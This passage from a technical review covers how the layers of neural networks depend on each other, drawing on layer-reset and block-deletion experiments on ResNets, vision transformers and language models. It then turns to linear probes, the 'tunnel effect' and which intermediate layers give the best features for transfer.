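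The table gives error rates. For "one block reset", the researchers re-initialised one block at a time and averaged the results over all blocks except the first of each stage. The last two columns are for networks trained with all of those blocks either fixed at their random starting weights or missing.

| Dataset | Network | Full network | One block reset | Blocks left random | Blocks missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
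| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

(The last column repeats itself because the three networks become the same one when only one block per stage remains.)

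Resetting one block raised the error less in deeper networks. On ImageNet, the average increase was 3.8 points in ResNet-50 but only 0.7 points in ResNet-152. The increase varied widely between blocks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In smaller networks such as ResNet-18, many blocks with identity connections were critical on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, a network with one block per stage comes within 0.7 points of ResNet-152, so the extra blocks contribute little. ResNet-152's tolerance of resets on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect spare capacity as much as weak dependence between layers. On ImageNet the gap is almost ten points, which makes its tolerance of resets there more informative.

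The researchers trained most of these networks without weight decay or batch normalisation, to limit other influences on the weights. This made the networks less accurate. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet was about 35%, and would have been 25.0% with both methods. The differences between layers were still pronounced in networks trained with these methods, so leaving them out did not cause the differences.

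### Several resets at once

Layers that can each tolerate a reset alone often cannot be reset together. In a network with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, re-initialising every layer above the first seriously harmed performance, even though each of those layers tolerated it alone. When the researchers re-initialised alternate layers instead, they could return about half of the layers to their starting weights together.

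Residual networks on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. ResNet-18 still performed fairly well when the researchers reset all blocks except the first of each stage, but deeper networks did not. Resetting every other block did much less harm, and ResNet-152 tolerated this in about half of its layers.

Resetting one layer at a time can therefore make layers look more independent than they are. Joint resets are closer to the 2014 control B4B, which discards four neighbouring layers together, but they don't include the retraining that follows in B4B.

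### Deleting blocks from residual networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed blocks from trained networks. A block normally computes y + f(y) from its input y, and after removal only y was passed on. They did this to a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network with 128 channels in every layer, so that any layer could be removed without a size mismatch.

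Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced it to chance, an error of about 90% on ten classes. The complete residual network had an error of 6.10%, and deleting one block made no noticeable difference unless the block reduced the image resolution. Deleting one of those had a modest effect, even though Veit and colleagues left the converting skip connection in place. A 200-layer network on ImageNet gave similar results, but the resolution-changing blocks mattered more.

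Veit and colleagues explain the difference by writing out the sum that a residual network computes. For two blocks with input y₀, it is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

In a residual network with two blocks, the signal can pass through both, either one or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. A plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

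Short paths are the most likely to survive. If d of the n blocks are gone, the share of paths through exactly x blocks that remain is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting one block from a 54-block network leaves intact 91% of the paths that pass through five blocks and 69% of those that pass through 17. Veit and colleagues found that paths of 5 to 17 blocks carried almost all of the gradient during training, although they make up only 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, which restricts training to short paths. Its error was 5.96%, about the same as that of a network trained with all its blocks at every step.

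As Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks, the error rose smoothly, as it would if they removed members from an ensemble (a group of networks whose predictions are averaged). Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, which is about a thousandth, not about a millionth as they write. The error was then around 20%, more than three times the original, though they call this a slight drop in performance. With 20 deletions, performance fell severely. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more random pairs of blocks.

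The comparison with an ensemble is limited because the members of an ensemble compute their answers separately. In the formula, f₂ is nonlinear and takes the sum of y₀ and f₁(y₀) as its input, so its output can't be split into a contribution from each path. The smooth rise in error shows that the network can do without many combinations of blocks, but not that the paths work independently.

### Removing blocks from vision transformers

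Each transformer block has two skip connections, one around the attention layer and one around a small fully connected network. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) removed the attention layer, the fully connected network or the whole block from vision transformers of several sizes. Some of these models were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and others were first trained on collections of about 13 million or 300 million images.

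Removing any single block except the first did not substantially reduce accuracy. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed several random blocks but always kept the first, accuracy fell gradually, and faster in smaller models. Models trained on more images lost more accuracy. The researchers suggest that these models use their blocks more fully, which again points to spare capacity as part of the explanation.

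Removing only attention or only the fully connected network did less harm than removing both. Bhojanapalli and colleagues take this as a sign of "limited coadaptation" within a block. But removing less of a network usually does less harm anyway, so the two parts could still depend on each other considerably. The result rules out only the extreme case in which each part is useless without the other, because removing one would then do as much harm as removing both.

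They also found that a block can be needed even when its activations are similar to those of the block before it. In the later blocks, the activations for the image patches hardly changed from one block to the next. But these models read the final answer from an extra position in the sequence, and the activations at that position changed rapidly in the same blocks. The later blocks mainly gather information for the classification at that position.

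### Removing and reordering blocks in language models

Deleting single layers from language models gave similar results. In an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) deleted each of the 32 blocks of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured how well the model still predicted text. Only the first block was crucial, and deleting any other caused a barely perceptible drop in performance.

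They connect this to an earlier argument by Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues about residual connections. Let h_j be the activations entering block j, F_j(h_j) what the block adds to them, and 𝓛(h) the loss if the network's final classifier were applied directly to h. If each addition is small, then approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L} \left\langle F_j(h_j), \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \right\rangle$$

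Each term in the sum is negative if the block moves the activations in a direction that lowers the loss. Training therefore leads each block to make its own improvement to a shared running result, and losing one of many small improvements should do little harm. In Pythia, the cosine similarity between a block's addition and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time in every block. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far more than chance would produce between vectors with over eight million components. The approximation ignores how a block changes the inputs to later blocks, so it can't show that those effects are small.

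Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disturbed many blocks at once. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 blocks, and the 24-block version of BERT. They left the first and last blocks alone and changed a growing number in the middle, in several ways:

- Skipping the middle blocks made performance fall gradually. Llama2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters followed a similar curve when the researchers plotted it against the share of blocks skipped.
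- Running the blocks in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them, so they can contribute even when their input comes from an unfamiliar neighbour.
- Running the blocks side by side on the same input and averaging their outputs also beat skipping them. It worked better still when the average went through the same blocks again, three times in all.
- Replacing all the middle blocks with copies of the central one was the worst change, and quickly brought performance down to guessing.

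The last result shows that the middle blocks do different things even though they can use each other's output. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one block pushed the activations steadily away from their usual range, but skipping blocks did not.

The order of blocks mattered more for mathematics and abstract reasoning than for commonsense questions or word prediction. In one example, Llama2 with its middle blocks running in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50. A model can therefore seem unaffected by such changes on one benchmark but lose an ability that another benchmark tests.

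Tamkin and colleagues found that after shuffling all 12 blocks of the smaller BERT and fine-tuning it, the model did little better than one with random weights. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' results, but the results may differ because Sun and colleagues kept the blocks at either end in place. In Llama2-7B, skipping one of the early blocks was catastrophic, and activations in the first and last few blocks differed clearly from those in the middle. The Llama2 results measure tolerance alone, while Sun and colleagues' BERT results also reflect fine-tuning after the change, as is usual for that model's benchmarks.

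Tolerance also varied between language models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less tolerant, especially of changes to layer order. Belrose and colleagues could delete almost any single block from a Pythia model of the same size, so this is another case where single deletions overstate tolerance. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

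### Do residual connections weaken dependence between layers?

The contrast between VGG and residual networks suggests that identity connections make a network less sensitive to changes in individual layers. Within residual networks, the sensitive blocks also tended to be those without an identity connection. But those blocks also change the resolution and number of channels, and each comes first in its stage, so the missing connection may not be the reason. The VGG and residual networks also differed in depth. The VGG network had 15 layers, so each did a larger share of the computation than one of the residual network's 54 blocks.

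Deletion is also a harsher test for a plain network, because the next layer may receive input very unlike what it was trained on. In a residual network, most of the signal can bypass the missing block, as it could with BERT's reset blocks. A residual network may therefore keep working because each block changes the signal only a little, even if a larger change would disrupt the later blocks. Disturbing both kinds of network equally, for instance with noise of the same relative size, could test whether residual networks also tolerate disturbance better.

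A skip connection does not guarantee that a block can be removed. The first block of a transformer has the same connections as every other block, yet Pythia and the vision transformers did not work without it. One plausible reason is that it turns raw embeddings into the form that all later blocks need, so no later block can compensate for its removal. Belrose and colleagues write that Veit and colleagues also found the first layer exceptionally important in residual networks, but the 2016 paper singles out only the blocks that change resolution.

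The lowest layers can be this critical and still be general. Layer 1 of AlexNet transferred almost perfectly between halves of ImageNet because its features suited both. Deleting a layer tests whether the network can do without it, and features that every task needs may be the hardest to do without.

Even if residual connections weaken dependence between trained layers, fragile co-adaptation may still occur in these networks. None of these experiments trained new upper layers on top of frozen lower ones. The experiment that left some ResNet blocks random was similar, but all the other layers trained together and could adjust to the random blocks. Sun and colleagues skipped some of Llama2-7B's blocks, then fine-tuned all the remaining ones, including the lower blocks, on science questions. Fine-tuning improved results if they had skipped fewer than 30% of the blocks and worsened them otherwise.

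A direct test would run the same-task control at every cut point on two networks that differ only in whether they have skip connections. Both would have to be shallow enough for the plain network to train well. If performance dropped at the middle cut points only in the plain network, that would be good evidence that residual connections prevent fragile co-adaptation. The two networks should differ in the middle because the control in the 2014 paper lost the most performance at layers 4 and 5 and had nearly recovered by layer 6, although Veit and colleagues cite that paper as having found more co-adaptation in later layers.

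## Reading features from intermediate layers

Resetting a layer shows whether a network needs it for its current task, but not how useful its features would be for another task. The least compute-intensive way to test that is with a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes one layer's activations as input while the network stays fixed.

### What a linear probe measures

If h(x) stands for a layer's activations on input x, the probe computes

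$$\text{softmax}\big(W h(x) + b\big)$$

and training adjusts only W and b. Researchers often average the activations over the positions in an image or text first, which keeps h(x) short. Zeiler and Fergus did much the same with AlexNet in 2013. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio turned probes into a general diagnostic tool in 2017 and found that accuracy rose with depth in convolutional networks, according to Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*.

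A7B trains only one new layer on top of the frozen ones, so it is already a linear probe. When the cut is lower, a transfer network trains several new layers, while a probe still trains only one. The probe has no upper layers to relearn, so fragile co-adaptation can't lower its score. However, the score measures only what a linear classifier can use directly, and additional new layers might extract much more.

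For example, suppose a layer has two units. Unit a is 1 if the left half of a picture is bright and −1 if it is dark, and unit b does the same for the right half. The new task is to tell pictures with matching halves from pictures with different halves, and all four combinations are equally common. A bright left half is no evidence either way, and neither is a bright right half, so a probe trained by logistic regression ends up giving every picture a probability of one half. But if the same frozen layer gets one new hidden layer with two units, their sum can be

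$$\max(a + b,\, 0) + \max(-a - b,\, 0)$$

which is 2 when the halves match and 0 when they differ. The layer scores at chance on the probe and is a perfect base for further layers. BERT's first six blocks were a milder case: probes on them did little better than guessing, yet keeping them helped a great deal after fine-tuning.

When probe accuracy rises from layer to layer, the classes are becoming easier to separate with a linear classifier, but the features aren't necessarily becoming more general. When accuracy falls, the later layer may have lost information, or it may have put the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

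### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained probes on every layer of image classifiers and found that the networks divided into two parts. In the lower part, which they call the extractor, accuracy on the training task rises quickly. In the upper part, the tunnel, it hardly rises at all. They put the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. CINIC-10 in this table combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes:

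| Network | Layers | Tunnel starts: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | layer 4 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 | layer 17 |

The tunnel still changes the features. Masarczyk and colleagues computed the covariance of each layer's activations across images and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. This count, the numerical rank, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. In the fully connected and VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes, in the tunnel. In VGG-19, the activations for images of the same class also moved closer together, and the class centres moved apart. In ResNet-34, the rank stayed higher and jumped briefly at layer 29, where one of the network's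 stages ends.

This compression does not reduce accuracy on the original ten classes, but it may do so on a task that depends on differences within a class, such as telling tabbies from Siamese cats. Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these new classes rose through the extractor, then fell in the tunnel along with the rank. In most of their experiments, the best layer to read was the last one before the tunnel. Among several other image collections, accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

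They show that fall only in plots, but a related experiment gives a sense of its size. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which made it forget much of the first task. A new classifier for the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy using the extractor's output directly, but only 56.1% when that output first passed through the tunnel, even though the tunnel had been saved after training on those same five classes.

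The tunnel was longer when the source task had fewer classes. In a ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, it started at layer 9 with three or five classes and at layer 17 with all ten. Most of the other shifts were only a layer or two. Removing classes also removes images, so having fewer images could explain the longer tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues reject this explanation because VGG-19 has equally long tunnels on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger CINIC-10. However, the tunnel in ResNet-34 starts at different layers on those two datasets.

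The tunnel's layers add almost nothing to accuracy on the source task, and they make the features less useful for other tasks mainly by removing variation. This doesn't fit well with the idea that features become steadily more specific with depth, which would mean that each additional layer adds some features that serve the source task at the expense of others. When Masarczyk and colleagues made their fully connected networks deeper, the tunnel still started at the fourth layer, so the additional layers only made it longer. A layer halfway up can therefore belong to the extractor in a shallow network but lie well inside the tunnel in a deep one.

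Tunnel layers still contribute to performance. Their weights changed much less in training than the extractor's, but performance dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their initial values. This agrees with *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, where networks still performed well when upper layers were reset one at a time, but not when they were all reset together. Without skip connections, the tunnel in a residual network started about two layers earlier and reduced performance on new classes more.

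### Which networks have tunnels

All these networks trained on 32×32-pixel images and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether tunnels also form under other conditions. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, 52 of them on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They then trained 8,604 probes, using eight new image collections for each network. Their main measure compares the layer just below the classifier with the best layer of the same network:

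$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{probe accuracy at the last layer before the classifier}}{\text{probe accuracy at the best layer}}$$

If r is 100, the network has no tunnel for that collection. Averaged over the eight collections, r was below 80 in 39 networks, between 80 and 90 in 13, between 90 and 95 in eight, and at least 95 in four. Harun and colleagues call an average below 80 a strong tunnel. These counts don't show how common tunnels are in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many unfavourable conditions. For example, half of the comparisons used networks trained without data augmentation.

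The number of classes mattered most for r. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, dividing it into 100 classes instead of ten greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images to each of 100 classes had much less effect. These results separate the two explanations that the earlier experiments had confounded, and support the one Masarczyk and colleagues preferred.

Augmentation (here random cropping and mirroring) raised the average r from 64 to 78. Greater depth lowered it, from 89 in an 11-layer VGG network to 69 in a 17-layer one. Early pooling also lowered r. On small images, VGG networks had an average r of 65 with pooling in every stage and 84 without it in the first two. Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer had the least effect.

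Image resolution had a less uniform effect. These are the average values of r for networks trained on ImageNet-100:

| Network | 32×32, no augmentation | 224×224, no augmentation | 32×32, augmentation | 224×224, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 11 layers | 78.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 97.6 |
| VGG, 17 layers | 46.2 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 41.3 | 80.8 | 71.8 | 88.2 |
| Small vision transformer | 95.3 | 63.6 | 95.9 | 93.3 |

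Harun and colleagues conclude that higher resolution weakens the tunnel. This holds for the convolutional networks, but in the vision transformer without augmentation, higher resolution strengthened the tunnel. The transformer's top layer scored about 32% on the new collections at either resolution, while its best layer improved. On NINCO, a set of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the published figures imply that the best layer went from about 50% with small images to 65% with large ones. So a strong tunnel can mean that the middle of the network has improved while the top has not.

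Harun and colleagues also probed eight publicly available networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. These results contradict the proposal by Masarczyk and colleagues that the tunnel is a general property of large networks. The revised hypothesis is that the tunnel starts closer to the output as the training data become more diverse, until it disappears. This fits the results for classes and augmentation, but Harun and colleagues also call the relationship proportional, which their evidence doesn't establish.

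The two groups disagree about whether tunnels are interchangeable. In the experiment with two sets of five CIFAR-10 classes, Masarczyk and colleagues combined the extractor saved after the first task with the tunnel saved after the second. Accuracy on the first task was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% with the original tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel compresses features in the same way for any task with the same number of classes. Harun and colleagues repeated the swap with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6% on small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% on large ones. With more classes to separate, layers that qualify as a tunnel by the 95% rule evidently learn something specific to their task.

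### The middle of a language model

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that an intermediate layer of a large language model beat the last one on nearly all of 32 tasks. On the revised hypothesis, one might expect no tunnel in these models, because they learn from varied text. The tasks included classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. The models ranged from BERT to Llama 3 and also included Mamba, which processes sequences without attention. The best layer was often near the middle of the network, and its average advantage was between 2 and 16 percentage points.

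Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised to the training objective. Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Their last layer has to represent what comes next, which is not the same as what the text is about.

They also measured compression. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of products between a text's token activations, and pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the entropy is

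$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

S is low if a few directions account for most of the variation. In autoregressive models, S dropped markedly around the middle of the network, while in BERT it changed less from layer to layer. So in these models the features that work best for other tasks lie near the most compressed layers, whereas in the image classifiers compression was associated with poor transfer. S measures the spread of words within a text, while numerical rank measures the spread of activations across images. Even so, compression alone doesn't show that features have become specific, because that depends on which differences a layer removes.

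Odonnat and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. They also looked inside the blocks. In a common design, a block with input x computes

$$u = x + \text{attention}\big(N_1(x)\big)$$

$$y = u + W_2\, \sigma\big(W_1 N_2(u)\big)$$

where N₁ and N₂ rescale their inputs, σ is a nonlinear function and y is the block's output. Earlier studies had mostly read y. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks:

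| Model | Last block, y | 60% of the way up, y | 60% of the way up, N₂(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% |

Across all nine models, moving a probe that read y from the last block to 60% depth gained only about half a point. Reading N₂(u) instead of y at that depth added about two more points. The best depth for N₂(u) was always between 50% and 70%. This confirms that the last block is not the best place to read a language model, but changing depth alone gained much less than the 16 points at the top of Skean and colleagues' range. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

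The difference within a block also affects how to interpret probes. N₂(u) and y come from the same u, only a step apart, so a gap of two points between them probably has more to do with how easily a linear classifier can use the features than with a change from general to specific.

### The last layers of vision models

For vision models, the best layer depends on both the training objective and the new task. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three large models: their own, trained to match images with captions (contrastive training); AIMv2, trained to produce captions; and DINOv2, trained on images alone. They froze each model, read features from one layer at a time and trained new components on top, such as an object detector or the connection to a language model.

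AIMv2 was best at answering questions about images, but its features for detecting and tracking objects peaked in the middle layers and got worse towards the output. DINOv2 was strong on spatial tasks, and its features for answering questions peaked in the middle. Some of the contrastive model's intermediate layers came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial ones, but in almost all cases its performance dropped rapidly near the output. In general, the drop was smaller for tasks closer to the model's training objective.

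The new components in these tests are much more powerful than a linear probe. An object detector has several layers of its own, so the set-up is closer to AnB. It is therefore hard to attribute the drop to the last layers merely rearranging information into a nonlinear form, because the detector would have had a good chance of recovering it.

Bolya and colleagues then attached a language model to three different layers of their 50-layer network and trained the network further, so its features could adapt. Captioning has its own scale, which can exceed 100:

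| Layer used | Questions about documents and charts | Captioning | Questions about photographs | Questions about videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

Keeping the last three layers lowered scores on documents and charts by nine points, made almost no difference on questions about photographs and videos, and slightly improved captioning. In the 2014 experiment, fine-tuning eliminated the drop in performance from copying layers, but here it did not fully do so, at least within the shorter training run the researchers used for this comparison.

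They discarded the layers above layer 47 and trained the remaining network further. The last remaining layer was then the best one for every type of language task, including finding the object a phrase refers to, which was not part of this training. The general features were already in the network, and further training brought them to the output.

These top layers differ from a tunnel because they are necessary for the training objective. Bolya and colleagues think that a contrastive network uses them to turn its features into a single summary of the image, and estimate that this takes about six layers in a smaller version of the network. As they improved the training method step by step, the best layer gained almost ten points on object detection, while the last layer stopped improving after the first step. One of the changes, a different way of combining the final activations, also moved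 the best layer closer to the output. The number of layers that become specific therefore depends partly on what the network has to produce.

Odonnat and colleagues found a weaker effect in 15 vision models tested on 18 classification datasets. The best features were most often inside the final block, at the hidden activations σ(W₁N₂(u)), rather than at its output. Hidden activations of this type, in any block, were best for 65% of model-dataset pairs. They usually have more dimensions than the block's output, which gives a linear classifier more features to use and may explain part of their advantage.

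The gain from choosing the best place to read varied widely across datasets. For a DINOv3 model with 307 million parameters, there was no gain on photographs of flowers, where the last block's output already scored 99.7%, but accuracy on quick hand drawings rose from 61.0% to 68.0%. Gains were generally larger on datasets where the standard probe did worse (a rank correlation of 0.87). Some of this is unavoidable, since a probe that scores 99.7% has almost no room to improve. The researchers also picked the best place using the test results, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be in use.

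Odonnat and colleagues ran a more convincing test by training probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and testing them on versions corrupted with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best place to read features from moved towards the input. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this shift.

Skean and colleagues named autoregressive training as the main reason for better middle layers, in vision as well as language. The newer results make that doubtful for vision. Of the four model families Odonnat and colleagues tested, AIMv2 is the autoregressive one. At 307 million parameters, it gained an average of 1.8 points from a better reading point, while standard vision transformers trained with labels gained 4.4. The families also differ in their training data, and those trained on more data gained less. This could also be why Harun and colleagues found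 so few tunnels in networks trained on ImageNet. Their new collections were mostly photographs of objects and animals, while the largest gains for Odonnat and colleagues came from drawings and other unusual images.

### Probe curves beside transfer curves

With both methods, features appear most specific near the output. Changing the task hurt AlexNet's performance most there, and accuracy falls there for probes on image classifiers with tunnels and for the more powerful readouts on large vision models. Task distance also matters for both methods. The transfer gap was larger for the man-made/natural split, and corruption moved the best point for reading features towards the input.

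Linear probes and frozen transfer place the start of specificity at different layers. In deeper layers, a new task's classes become easier to separate linearly, but information that the source task doesn't need disappears. Probe accuracy peaks where this loss starts to outweigh the gain in separability. The loss may have started several layers earlier, so the peak tends to place the start of specificity too late. Frozen transfer has less of this problem because the new layers trained on top can make up for classes that are not yet linearly separable. In the middle of the network, however, separating co-adapted layers can lower transfer accuracy even when the task stays the same.

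Even two definitions based on probes can place the start of the tunnel several layers apart. In a 17-layer VGG network trained on small images, Harun and colleagues found that accuracy on new datasets started to fall at layer 9. By the rule that Masarczyk and colleagues used, which is based only on accuracy on the source task, the tunnel started at layer 14. Between those layers, accuracy on the source task was still rising while the features were becoming less useful for other tasks. This pattern looks much more like the shift Yosinski and colleagues had described than like a tunnel.

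The transfer gap also compares copied features with a network trained on the target task, while r compares one layer with the other layers of the same network. A network without a tunnel can still have features that suit the new task badly. An 11-layer VGG network trained on large, augmented ImageNet-100 images had an r of 99.8 for aircraft, so its last layer was practically as good as its best. But accuracy on aircraft from that layer was only 28.6%, far below that of Kornblith and colleagues' much stronger network trained on aircraft alone.
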